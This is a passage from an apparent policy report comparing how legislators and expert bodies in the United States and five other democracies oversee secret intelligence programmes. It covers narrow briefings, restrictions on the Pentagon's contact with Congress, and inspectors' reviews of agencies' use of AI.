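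The letter proves that Rockefeller raised concerns on the day of his first briefing, but not what he told officials at later ones. Legislators could not take notes, so neither senator had a record that might have settled the matter. A similar dispute arose over a White House meeting on 10 March 2004, to which officials called the Gang of Eight after the acting attorney general, James Comey, had refused to certify the programme. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue. Rockefeller and other Democrats who were there denied it.

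Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, two of Barack Obama's intelligence chiefs, told the Senate in 2009 that officials should not have used narrow briefings for this programme. They said the wiretapping collected information and was not a covert action, so the Gang of Eight procedure did not apply. Blair added that the restriction had prevented the committees from doing their oversight work. The Bush administration's best legal defence was the clause that lets officials withhold detail from the committees to protect sources and methods. But Congress had said in 1980 that it expected officials to use this clause only in "extremely rare circumstances", and for certain sensitive aspects of a programme.

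Republicans objected too. Arlen Specter chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles surveillance law. In June 2006, more than four years after the programme began, he complained to Cheney that the administration's position rejected the practice of having judges approve wiretaps and belittled Congress's constitutional role.

A staff lawyer at the first briefing would probably have asked how the programme complied with the 1978 act and whether anyone had written down the legal reasoning. The answers could have exposed the weakness that the inspectors general reported in 2009. Congress might not have acted on them, since many members supported aggressive surveillance after the attacks.

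### Why complex technology makes this worse

Rockefeller lacked both a lawyer and a technician, and the need for a technician grows with the complexity of the system. A legislator can use ordinary political experience to judge a CIA plan to send missiles to a foreign government, but not to judge software that selects which messages an analyst should read, because whether the software is acceptable depends on numbers she may not know to ask for.

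Suppose officials tell the Gang of Four about an AI system that scans 10 million messages a day for signs of terrorist plots. They call it 99% accurate, meaning that it flags 99% of messages from plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 of the messages come from plotters, the system flags 99 of them along with about 100,000 innocent messages, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The officials' description is true, and a statistician on the staff would quickly see what it implies, but a senator briefed without one could leave believing that 99% of the flagged messages came from plotters.

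The ban on notes also makes it harder for legislators to oversee a system that changes. If the agency retrains the model every month, a senator needs last year's error rates to judge this year's, and she may have to rely on her memory or on the agency for them.

AI opacity adds a difficulty that Rockefeller did not face. If he had asked why the NSA was intercepting a certain phone, someone at the agency could presumably have told him. An official who says nobody knows why a model flagged a certain person may be telling the truth, but she may also be hiding that the agency never tested the model on similar people. A technician could find out by asking which tests the agency had run and what they had found.

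### The executive's case for narrow briefing

Officials argue first that wider briefings can endanger lives. In April 1980 Carter sent troops to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees in advance. Surprise was the rescuers' main protection, and a leak could have led to the deaths of rescuers and hostages. "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life," a senior Republican on the Senate committee said afterwards, defending Carter. In written answers for their confirmation hearings, Panetta and James Clapper, later director of national intelligence, left open the option of briefing only the committees' leaders in exceptional cases. Panetta cited cases where disclosure would put lives at risk.

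The executive also has less control over legislators than over its own officials. It can investigate an official's background, withdraw her clearance and dismiss her, but members of Congress need no clearance and answer to voters. Each additional legislator it briefs is therefore a risk it cannot easily manage. Officials can also reach eight people in an hour more easily than two whole committees. Rockefeller himself accepted this, and in 2009 he and the Republican Olympia Snowe supported a bill that kept the Gang of Eight because it could be useful for "quick and timely notifications" of extraordinarily sensitive covert actions.

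Presidents of both parties also claim a constitutional power to protect secrets, including by withholding notice. In 2009 the House intelligence committee voted to let the committees, rather than the president, decide who could see a finding. Obama's White House warned that his advisers would recommend a veto. Republicans on the committee wrote that courts had repeatedly recognised the president's authority in national security, and that this authority had to be balanced against that of Congress. Congress kept the Gang of Eight and settled for the 180-day review.

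Narrow briefing may also be the only alternative to no briefing. Bayh was furious that Carter had kept the rescue from him, but he proposed briefing a smaller group so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress created the Gang of Eight later that year.

The argument from risk to life is strongest for an operation that is over within days, like the hostage rescue, where it justifies a delay, and much weaker for a programme that runs for years. The executive's fear of telling more people also has to be weighed against the number who already know. When Congress revised the law in 1991, its negotiators expected the executive to restrict knowledge as tightly among its own officials as in Congress. One cleared lawyer and one cleared engineer for each committee would add four people to those who know.

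Supporters of the system reply that the leaders can already act without staff. Cumming cites Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House intelligence committee and dismissed claims of helplessness as "nuts". Hoekstra said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. But Hoekstra belonged to the president's party, and there is no sign that Rockefeller, who did not, got an answer.

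### Who leaks

The evidence on leaks does not point specifically to Congress. In June 2025 someone leaked an intelligence assessment that American strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, although Trump had said they "obliterated" it. The White House then planned to restrict what it shared through CAPNET, the system members of Congress use to read classified documents. Truthout's *White House Plans to Limit Intel Sharing With Congress Over Leaked Doc* found no credible evidence that a member of Congress leaked the assessment.

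Three months earlier, senior officials had discussed an attack in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, after one of them had mistakenly added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Goldberg later wrote that the military would ordinarily have judged the information top secret, although the administration insisted that none of it was classified. In August 2026 The Washington Post published warnings from military chiefs to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, about prolonging the war with Iran. The warnings came from an internal Pentagon document, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon furious over military recommendation leak regarding Iran war*.

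Legislators have disclosed secrets too. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. Investigators publicly identify few leakers, so nobody can say with confidence which branch leaks more. But the recent cases show that withholding secrets from Congress would not stop leaks, because the executive branch also leaks.

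### The Pentagon limits contact with Congress

On 15 October 2025 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered nearly everyone in the Department of Defense to get approval from its legislative affairs office before dealing with Congress. CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress* reports that the order covered the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the service secretaries and the regional commanders. Hegseth and Feinberg wrote that unauthorised contact could undermine the department's priorities "no matter how well-intentioned". The office would also control replies to lawmakers' letters, visits to bases and legally required reports, according to Winkie's *Hegseth clamps down on military communications with Congress*. The inspector general, general counsel and comptroller were exempt, and whistleblowers kept their legal protections.

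The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called Hegseth's approval requirement an internal review that would improve accuracy and would not change "how or from whom Congress receives information". According to *Hegseth requires Pentagon's approval of interactions with Congress* (Cone, 2025), a policy of central coordination already existed, but nobody had enforced it. Winkie suggested a motive unrelated to secrecy. The armed services lobby Congress for their own projects, and the Navy had recently saved a stealth fighter that Hegseth's Pentagon had tried to defund.

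Disagreement inside the Pentagon is useful to overseers, although a defence secretary has good reason to want his department to present one budget. An engineer who doubts a targeting system may mention it to committee staff in a routine conversation, but is less likely to if she first needs permission from an office that answers to the secretary. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman and retired Air Force general, wrote in November 2025 that he already saw "military members being afraid to communicate" (2paragraphs' *Pete Hegseth Slammed for Silencing Military Staff, Cutting Off Congress* (2025)).

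Three days after Bacon's post, senators of both parties complained at an Armed Services Committee hearing. Dan Sullivan, a Republican, said he could not get a response from Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, even though "we're on your team". Austin Dahmer, a nominee for a senior post, said the Pentagon had briefed lawmakers three times on its plan to cut troops in Romania. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, stopped the hearing to say those briefings had not happened. Dahmer then said there seemed to have been a miscommunication (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Republican lawmakers lash out at Pentagon for keeping them in the dark*, a Reuters report).

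The administration briefed Congress widely when the war with Iran began in 2026. On 3 March, Hegseth joined the secretary of state, the CIA director and the country's top general in giving classified briefings to the entire Senate and then the full House (Zengerle, Morgan and Martina, 2026, *Trump's national security team pushes war on Iran in Congress*). Later that month, after another classified briefing, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, still said members were not getting nearly enough information about war plans (The New York Times, 2026, *Republicans Know This War Is Going Badly*). A briefing for hundreds of members leaves each one little time to press a question, and those outside the national security committees have few cleared aides.

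### Pauses in intelligence reports

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the flow of intelligence to Congress had slowed and twice briefly stopped (carried in full by NDTV as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*). Lawmakers and their staff stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, in the days after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press.

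The account of the pauses comes from two anonymous people familiar with the matter. An official from the director's office told Reuters that it had kept its assessments close to "historic trendlines", which describes how many it wrote but not whether Congress received them. Each pause came just after a major use of force, when legislators had most reason to ask questions.

In 2025, Gabbard's office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections. Her successor, Jay Clayton, resumed the briefings after taking over in August 2026. Their return under a new director suggests that the information Congress gets depends heavily on individual officials, despite the legal duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed".

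Even the Gang of Eight gained access to a whistleblower's complaint marked as an urgent concern only in February 2026, more than nine months after the whistleblower filed it. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a letter to Gabbard about the delay. The intelligence agencies' inspector general attributed the delay partly to Gabbard's claim that her acting general counsel had never told her she still had to provide security guidance for the complaint.

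### Refused visits to bases

Legislators can check a briefing by going to see for themselves. *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that five senators spent 65 days inspecting military sites around the world in 1943, and that members who visited Vietnam returned with accounts that contradicted Richard Nixon's claims of success. Evelyn Farkas, a former Senate aide and Pentagon official, recalled a trip during the Iraq war on which members saw that armoured vehicles held up poorly against roadside bombs. Both parties then pushed for better ones. Visits reveal less about software than about vehicles, but legislators could still watch how long officers spend checking each target a system recommends.

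On 3 March 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon not to support any congressional trip to the Central Command region, which includes the Gulf, without his approval. In October the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who sits on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, asked to see Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, which Iranian drones had damaged. The Pentagon refused, and he could not get a briefing from American officers in the region either (Military Times' *Pentagon barred Qatar base access to hide Iran war damage* (2026)). Murphy called it a "cover-up" of the war's cost. A Pentagon official replied that the department had told his office before the trip and applied the rule evenly.

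The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon had also turned away Joni Ernst, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee. Her case supports the claim of even treatment and makes a purely partisan motive less likely. It does not resolve Murphy's complaint, because both senators sit on committees that oversee the Pentagon.

In October 2023 a Democratic administration's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, also suspended support for congressional travel to Israel, citing the risk and the burden on troops in almost the same words as Hegseth's order (CBS News' *Pentagon pauses support for congressional travel to Israel*). Officials said Austin wanted to discourage "combat tourism". Hegseth's order is broader, covering a whole region rather than one country, and it remained in force after active fighting had paused.

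*Пентагон ограничил конгрессменам доступ к информации о войне с Ираном* (2026), a summary of The Atlantic's report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also gives the Pentagon's side. Central Command counted about 60 meetings, calls and other contacts with Congress during the year. But some Republican senators criticised the Pentagon for keeping Democrats out of certain classified briefings. The Pentagon also left questions from the Congressional Budget Office unanswered, so the office had to use public sources to estimate equipment losses, which it put at $1.9 billion or more.

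Murphy said he would draft a law requiring the Pentagon to let members of Congress into overseas bases. He did not expect it to pass before the end of 2026, but planned to raise it during the next year's debates on defence spending and the defence authorisation act.

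## Choosing between members of parliament and expert overseers

The United States leaves most oversight of its secret programmes to members of Congress. A few of them may have to hear about the most sensitive programmes without staff or notes. Other democracies also have committees of legislators, but many have added standing bodies of judges, lawyers and engineers whose main job is to inspect the intelligence agencies. The table compares eleven bodies in six countries. "Operations" means individual operations, such as the surveillance of one group, rather than budgets and general policy.

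| Body | Who sits | Who appoints | Sees operations? | Can demand documents? | Technologists? | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) | 9 MPs and peers | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Mostly finished ones | Yes, but a minister can refuse | Too few posts to hire them as of March 2025 | Yes, redacted; some reports stay secret |
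| Britain: Commons Defence Committee | MPs | MPs, by election | No | No routine access to secret ones | Part-time advisers | Yes |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) | MPs and senators | Cabinet, on the prime minister's advice | Yes, unless a minister blocks review of a current one | Yes, with exceptions | Mostly general analysts | Yes, redacted |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Up to 7 non-legislators | Cabinet, after the prime minister consults other parties | Yes | Yes, except cabinet secrets | Yes | Yes, redacted |
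| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | Bundestag members | Bundestag | Those the government must report, and others on request | Yes, but the government can refuse on set grounds | Can commission an expert by a two-thirds vote | Yes, in general terms |
| Germany: Independent Control Council | 6 senior jurists, with an inspection staff | The control panel elects the jurists | Yes, some before they start | Yes | Yes, on the staff | Little |
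| Netherlands: TIB, which reviews warrants | 3 members, at least 2 with experience as judges | Government, from parliament's nominees | Yes, before they start | Yes, to decide a request | Usually one member | Yearly report |
| Netherlands: CTIVD, which inspects the services | Lawyers and other experts | Government, from parliament's nominees | Yes, during and after | Yes, with direct access to systems | Yes | Yes, with secret annexes |
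| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | MPs and senators | Both chambers | No | Yes, except operationally sensitive ones | General staff | Yes |
| Australia: Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | One official, with staff | Government, after consulting the opposition leader | Yes | Yes, and can compel testimony | A few | Yes, in summary |
| Norway: EOS Committee | 7 non-legislators, 5 of them with political backgrounds | Parliament | Yes, mainly afterwards | Yes, and can search systems; most sensitive material excluded | One member's specialism, plus staff | Yes |

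### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) in 1994 and strengthened it in the Justice and Security Act 2013. It oversees seven organisations, including MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition, but the members elect their own chair. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over the government's preferred candidate, and the Conservative Party suspended Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months.

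Under the 2013 act, agency heads must give the committee the information it requests unless a minister decides otherwise. A minister can withhold information on national security grounds if it could identify sources, concerns particular operations, or came from a foreign government that has not agreed to its disclosure. Ministers can also withhold anything they would think it proper to withhold from an ordinary parliamentary committee.

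The committee can examine an operation on its own initiative only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. Otherwise, the prime minister must ask it to do so or the agencies must volunteer information. Like many American notification duties, this rule suits activities that start and finish. The committee could study the policy behind software that screens messages every day for years, but it might have to wait indefinitely to see what the software did in particular cases.

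Before the committee publishes a report, the agencies can ask it to remove passages. If the committee refuses and an agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must appear before it to argue the case. The prime minister then checks the text, and the committee can publish only once he confirms that it contains nothing harmful or the committee has removed the harmful passages. This check lets a prime minister delay a report. The committee's report on Russian influence in British politics was due in March 2019, but the next committee published it only after that December's general election. The Institute for Government attributes the delay to the committee's conclusions rather than any need to protect secrets.

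The committee also depends on the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, for its staff and budget. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) traces the problem to 2013, when the committee's remit grew to include two Cabinet Office units, so that the department employed the people who were supposed to oversee it. Both sides agreed that this was untenable, but a plan to move the staff to Parliament fell through. The government promised safeguards, which the committee says officials have "completely ignored". The committee also reports "exceptional pressure" on its staff but gives no examples.

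In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee had 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024/25 it had nine posts and £1.425 million, while the two Cabinet Office units had grown from just over 150 people to about 350. The committee said it could not bring in subject experts with so few posts. Shortly before the 2024 election the deputy prime minister agreed to 15 extra posts, but officials did not act on this before Parliament dissolved. The committee had no members from 30 May to 16 December 2024. The Cabinet Office has since agreed to the requested increase in staff and money, according to Jarvis's ministerial answer (2026), *Intelligence and Security Committee*. The committee also wants its own office, separate from the department, which will probably need a change in the law.

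The ISC's remit has gaps too. Since 2018 British governments have spread national security work across ordinary departments, such as those for business and education. The agreement that lists the bodies the ISC oversees does not fully reflect this change, and the committees that oversee those departments lack the vetted staff, secure computers and secure storage to examine secret work.

The Commons Defence Committee, which examines the Ministry of Defence, has the same weakness. The ISC's remit within the ministry covers only intelligence and cyber operations, so an army targeting system would fall mainly to the Defence Committee, which cannot routinely read secret documents about it. In June 2026 the government said it would seek a special committee of MPs, appointed by the prime minister, to examine spending on nuclear weapons and submarines (Cabinet Office, *Parliamentary scrutiny of the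 Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2026). A similar committee could examine military AI, but its members would also depend on the prime minister for their appointment.

Parliament has nonetheless found a new use for the ISC's access to secret material. In February 2026 the Commons used a humble address, a formal demand for government papers, to obtain documents about the former minister and ambassador Peter Mandelson. Ministers sent the committee passages they wanted to remove on security grounds. Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told the committee's chair in November that her staff would review a further batch in the same way. Members of Parliament who could not see the secret passages could at least rely on a cross-party committee that had seen them.

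### Canada and Australia divide the work

Canada set up NSICOP in 2017 and NSIRA two years later. NSICOP's members are legislators with security clearances, but it is not a committee of Parliament. It reports to the prime minister, who can order it to remove secret material before Parliament receives a report. Its members cannot rely on parliamentary immunity if they reveal what they learn. NSIRA can review national security work in any federal department, whereas the ISC complains that its own remit leaves some departments' work out. NSIRA can see everything except cabinet secrets, but ministers can keep some operational information from NSICOP.

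In Australia, a joint parliamentary committee reviews the intelligence agencies' administration and spending and examines security bills, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations. The inspector-general reviews those, and can enter agency premises, require documents and question officials under oath. If an agency bought software to flag suspicious travellers, the committee could ask what it cost and the inspector-general could check whom it had flagged, but neither could easily judge whether the results justified the price.

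### The originator rule and Germany's selector lists

Intelligence agencies share information on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on, or use it for a new purpose, without the supplier's consent. This originator rule, also called the third-party rule, encourages sharing, because an agency that fears for an informant's life will give more to a partner if it can control where the information goes. But if a parliament counts as a third party, the rule also keeps the information from the people who oversee the recipient. They could be denied a great deal of information, since the ISC found that almost every part of modern intelligence work relies on or benefits from foreign partners.

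Germany's courts considered this problem after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in 2013. The NSA had given the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, selectors (search terms such as phone numbers and email addresses). The BND ran them against communications it intercepted at Bad Aibling in Bavaria and sent the results to the Americans. The Bundestag set up an inquiry in 2014. The following year it emerged that some selectors had targeted European governments and companies, and that the BND had rejected roughly 40,000 of them. The inquiry asked for the list of rejected selectors.

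The government refused because the United States had not consented. Instead, it appointed Kurt Graulich, a retired federal judge, to read the list and report on it. Graulich concluded that many entries broke the two countries' agreement. Opposition members of the inquiry still wanted to see the list for themselves and took the government to the Constitutional Court.

In October 2016 the court ruled for the government. It accepted that the inquiry's right to evidence covered the list in principle, but weighed that right against the government's interest in keeping the intelligence services able to work with allies. Germany did not have sole authority to release the list, and handing it over without American consent could have damaged that cooperation. The court also thought that Graulich's report and the government's other evidence already gave the inquiry enough information to judge the BND's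 conduct without the individual selectors.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the details of a search programme are in its search terms. A legislator with only a summary has to accept someone else's decision about which terms were improper. Graulich's findings were critical, but the government had chosen him and set his task.

The court took a different approach in 2020, when it struck down much of the law on the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. It required independent oversight with full access and said that the third-party rule must not obstruct that oversight. Germany could meet this requirement by agreeing with its partners that the overseers would not count as third parties. Parliament then created the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022 and approves the BND's main surveillance measures in advance. The parliamentary panel did not gain the same access,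 because the government's duty to inform it still covers only material that the German services have the right to release.

Norway also restricts what its expert overseers may see. The EOS Committee has no access to "particularly sensitive information" held by the Norwegian Intelligence Service, the country's foreign intelligence agency, which includes the identities of foreign partners' human sources and some of their most sensitive operations. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), the Storting, Norway's parliament, introduced the restriction in 1999. The committee asked in 2013 whether it should continue, and the Storting kept it in 2017. The service regularly tells the committee how much information falls into this category and gives it access to the material once it is no longer so sensitive.

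The committee can still examine how its own country's service deals with partners. In 2025 it considered cases where a foreign partner collects information on Norway's behalf. It concluded that the partner should stop almost immediately once Norwegian law no longer allows the collection, and should report any breach of its instructions. Overseers can also be asked about intelligence sent abroad. In September 2024 three academics and activists asked New Zealand's inspector-general to investigate whether the country's intelligence was reaching Israel (Zerda, 2025).

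AI systems that combine several countries' intelligence could make the rule harder to work around. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. If a target's rank depended on a Dutch intercept, an American satellite image and a model trained on both, a legislator in either country who asked why the target ranked so high might need the other country's consent to receive a full answer.

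### Norwegian and Dutch inspectors

An overseer with direct access does not have to know which document to request. The EOS Committee can search the Norwegian services' computer systems without telling the services what it is looking for. In 2025 it carried out 18 inspections and opened 26 cases on its own initiative. Members spend about a fifth of their working time on the committee and its chair about 30%, so much of the work falls to the permanent staff. The committee spent NOK 52 million (roughly £3.8 million) in 2025, more than twice the ISC's budget for 2024/25, although the EOS Committee also handles complaints about security clearances.

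The committee's special report of November 2025 illustrates why technical knowledge matters. Norwegian law lets the intelligence service store metadata from cross-border cables, such as a message's sender and time, in bulk for up to 18 months. The service may store the content of messages only for specific targets that a court has approved. But it had been keeping the subject lines of emails in its bulk metadata store. The service agreed that subject lines are content and that the storage was unlawful. The committee criticised it for responding too slowly and for using bought-in software that was not tailored to its needs. A legislator told in a briefing that the service stored only metadata in bulk would probably not have thought to ask about subject lines.

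The committee also checks how officials use powers that parliament granted. When Norway let its police security service use secret surveillance to prevent crimes as well as investigate them, the bill's drafters expected preventive use "to a very limited extent". The committee reviewed all Oslo District Court rulings on secret surveillance in terrorism and espionage cases over a limited period and found that 91% of the underlying requests came from preventive work. This suggests that preventive use, intended as an exception, has become the norm, though the percentage does not show how many people were under surveillance.

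The Netherlands gives its experts stronger powers. The TIB reviews a minister's approval for hacking, cable interception and other intrusive methods before the services begin, and its rulings are binding. The services complained that prior review was too slow, and a 2024 law moved some of this checking to the CTIVD for investigations of states that run hostile cyber operations. The CTIVD can now halt these investigations while they are running. Bert Hubert, a software developer on the TIB, resigned in 2022 over the proposal, which would remove much of the technical assessment he did. The change may suit fast-moving cyber operations better, but it relies on inspectors to notice problems after the work has begun.

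Dutch legislators use the experts' work both in public and in secret. The House of Representatives' committee on the intelligence services, the CIVD, consists mainly of party leaders. It asked the expert body, the CTIVD, to examine the intelligence service's conduct in the case of Ahmad Mola Nissi, an Iranian-Dutch activist whom a gunman killed in 2017, and discussed the report with the government. In another case, the CTIVD found that the civilian service, the AIVD, had in some respects acted carelessly and unlawfully. According to the Dutch government, parliament received a public report and the CIVD received the secret version.

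### What overseers have published about AI

The fullest published review is by New Zealand's inspector-general, Horsley (2026). In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, he examined how the country's two intelligence agencies assess, approve and use AI systems. He put the technical details in a classified report and published a summary in June 2026. He found that the agencies had been cautious, and that neither let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts, and staff understood that a person had to check the results.

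That is reassuring about the material that reaches an analyst, but human review of the selected items cannot reveal what the software wrongly left out. An overseer would need to sample the discarded material to find those errors. Horsley's published summary does not mention such sampling, though his classified report may cover it.

Horsley also noted that New Zealand's intelligence law does not mention AI. An agency needs a warrant for an intrusion, such as covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises only the intrusion, not the use of AI to process the information collected. An agency could therefore begin using AI on that information without raising a new legal question for the officials who approve its warrants.

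Horsley criticised the agencies' records because guidance on AI tools was spread across their filing systems and some documents did not explain the risks well enough. An internal expert group is now building a central list of the systems in use and a framework for judging their risks. Horsley wants the agencies to build independent oversight into their procedures while they are still adopting the technology. Norway has already tried this with its cable surveillance, where the law requires the intelligence service to help the overseers. The EOS Committee asked for oversight functions to be built into the system and followed their development in 2025, before the service had finished buying the system.

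The EOS Committee also chose AI as a focus of its 2025 inspections of the intelligence service and held its annual conference on AI and oversight. Its public chapter on the service contains no finding about a particular AI system. In Canada, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025. It covers the use of AI in national security and intelligence activities and could become the first broad study of such use by an expert body in a larger country.

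In July 2026 ministers accepted most of the CTIVD's recommendations on how the two Dutch services handle large datasets, at least in part, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). The government told parliament that many of the problems came from poor technical management of the data and weak internal checks on who had access to what. An agency with those weaknesses would struggle to show which data it had used to train an AI model.

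In May 2021 the ISC began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing that took more than four years. The prime minister received the report in January 2026 and the government replied in March, but both documents are closed (Starmer, 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*). The public therefore cannot judge the committee's findings or the government's answer.

An ordinary committee can do more in public when people outside government hold the information. In October 2026 British MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, followed by representatives of four AI companies and then government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). That session could help MPs understand the models that agencies buy, but not what the agencies do with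 them.

### Legislators, experts or both

Unlike expert overseers, legislators can refuse funding, change the law and make ministers defend decisions in public. Voters can also remove legislators from office. Norway's EOS Committee, an expert body, cannot instruct the services, and its access to foreign partners' secrets depends on the Storting, the national parliament. Expert bodies also tend to have a narrower remit. The EOS Committee may judge whether the services obey the law and respect people's rights, but not whether they are effective. If an AI system were lawful but found almost no genuine threats, the committee might have no grounds to object. A parliament that approves the system's funding can also consider whether it is worth having.

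Experts have more time, continuity and technical skill than members of parliament. A judge or engineer on a fixed term keeps her seat when a prime minister calls an election, while Britain's committee did not exist for more than six months in 2024. Governments also appear more willing to share information with experts. Germany gave its jurists access to foreign material that it can still keep from legislators, and Canada gave NSIRA wider access than NSICOP. An agency that fears leaks may more easily trust a few permanent officials than politicians who have a public audience.

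Expert overseers are not necessarily independent of government. In Canada and Australia the government appoints them, though it must first consult the opposition. The chair of Norway's oversight committee left in February 2025 to become justice minister, which made her responsible for the police security service she had been overseeing. Nothing suggests that she had been lenient, but an overseer who might join the government has a reason not to annoy it. Experts who work closely with an agency for years may also come to share its view of what is normal, and the public cannot directly replace them.

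These comparisons cannot prove which design works best, because the countries also differ in agency size, law and politics. Still, the record favours a combination in which experts carry out inspections and legislators direct the experts' work and use the results. The Dutch handling of the Nissi case is a practical model, because elected members chose the question and professional investigators answered it. Norway's Storting can similarly order its committee to investigate. An expert board, as proposed in the United States, would give Congress a similar partner.

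A combination of legislators and experts is more likely to work under three conditions. Parliament, not the government, should choose the experts and control their budget, to avoid the dispute that weakened Britain's committee. The experts need access to foreign material, or neither group will be able to oversee an important part of the agencies' work. They also need to give cleared legislators their full findings, because readers of a public summary like Horsley's may be told that the agencies are careful but cannot check the evidence.

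## Having the time, skill and motive to look

Expert inspectors can do little to help a legislature that ignores their findings, and some members of Congress make little use of the access they already have. Secrecy may therefore limit oversight less than it seems to. Overseeing secret programmes takes time and technical skill, and it wins few votes.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In a "police patrol" system, legislators inspect agencies themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress lets citizens and interest groups do the watching and steps in when they complain. Congress can give these outsiders access to information, a right to challenge decisions in court and help with organising (Magazinnik,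 2020, lecture notes for the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*).

Legislators who want to be re-elected should prefer alarms. A patrol takes time and may find problems no voter cares about, while an alarm takes almost no effort and leads them to a constituent who will be grateful for help. If the government underpays a farm subsidy, farmers notice, their association calls a senator from Iowa, and the senator takes credit for fixing it. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress could hold few inspections and still keep agencies accountable.

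Secrecy makes it harder for the public to alert legislators to problems. People cannot complain about a programme they have never heard of, and they will struggle to bring a case if they cannot show that it affected them. Travellers wrongly flagged by the same faulty software have no way to find one another and organise. Leakers, whistleblowers and contractors can still raise the alarm, but often late. The NSA's warrantless wiretapping ran for four years before a newspaper reported it.

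Congress therefore has to rely on patrols to oversee secret programmes, although its members have less reason to do this than any other kind of oversight. Many scholars thought that Congress generally got the balance about right. *Eyes on Spies* (2011), a book review from Opinio Juris, notes that Amy Zegart flatly denies this is true of intelligence.

### Zegart's evidence

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Congress has limited its own ability to oversee intelligence. Her essay *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* gives the main figures from her comparison of the intelligence committees with others that oversee large parts of government.

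| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005, open and closed | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills the Senate committee considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Senate members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
| House members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 5% | Armed Services 32%; Banking 23% |
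| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Armed Services up 59%; Banking about the same |

Hearings are better evidence than bills of how much an intelligence committee does. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, such a committee puts much of its work into one annual bill with a classified annex that agencies treat as binding. Counting bills therefore understates how much the committee does.

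Few members arrive with any knowledge of the subject. In 2009 only two of the 535 members of Congress had worked in an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the armed services committees' members typically had military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight years on the committee. The Senate dropped its term limit in 2005, but the House still had one when Zegart wrote. Defenders of the limit say it stops members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart doubts this was the real reason, because the armed services committees face the same danger and have no limit. She thinks the limit suits members who want to move to a committee that does more for their voters.

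Members of Congress gain little electorally from overseeing intelligence. Of 25,189 interest groups listed in a 2008 directory, about 4% dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and no state depends on intelligence the way Iowa depends on farming. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. Members also have to read classified documents in a secure room, and one anonymous committee aide estimated that fewer than half did so. Although this is only one person's estimate, more disclosure would not fix that kind of neglect.

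Congress also divides its power over money. The intelligence committees recommend budgets, but appropriators decide them, and agencies that dislike a committee's decision can appeal to the appropriators in private. Kit Bond, then the Senate committee's vice chairman, said the appropriators usually got through the whole intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes". In 2004 Jay Rockefeller, his predecessor, revealed that the committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel a secret programme, and that the appropriators had overruled it. The New York Times reported that the programme was a satellite system whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and which could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. The committee had the information, the expertise and the will to act, but not control of the money. The Senate rejected a proposal to give the intelligence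 committees that control by 73 votes to 24, and all but one of its appropriators voted against it.

### Separating motive from secrecy

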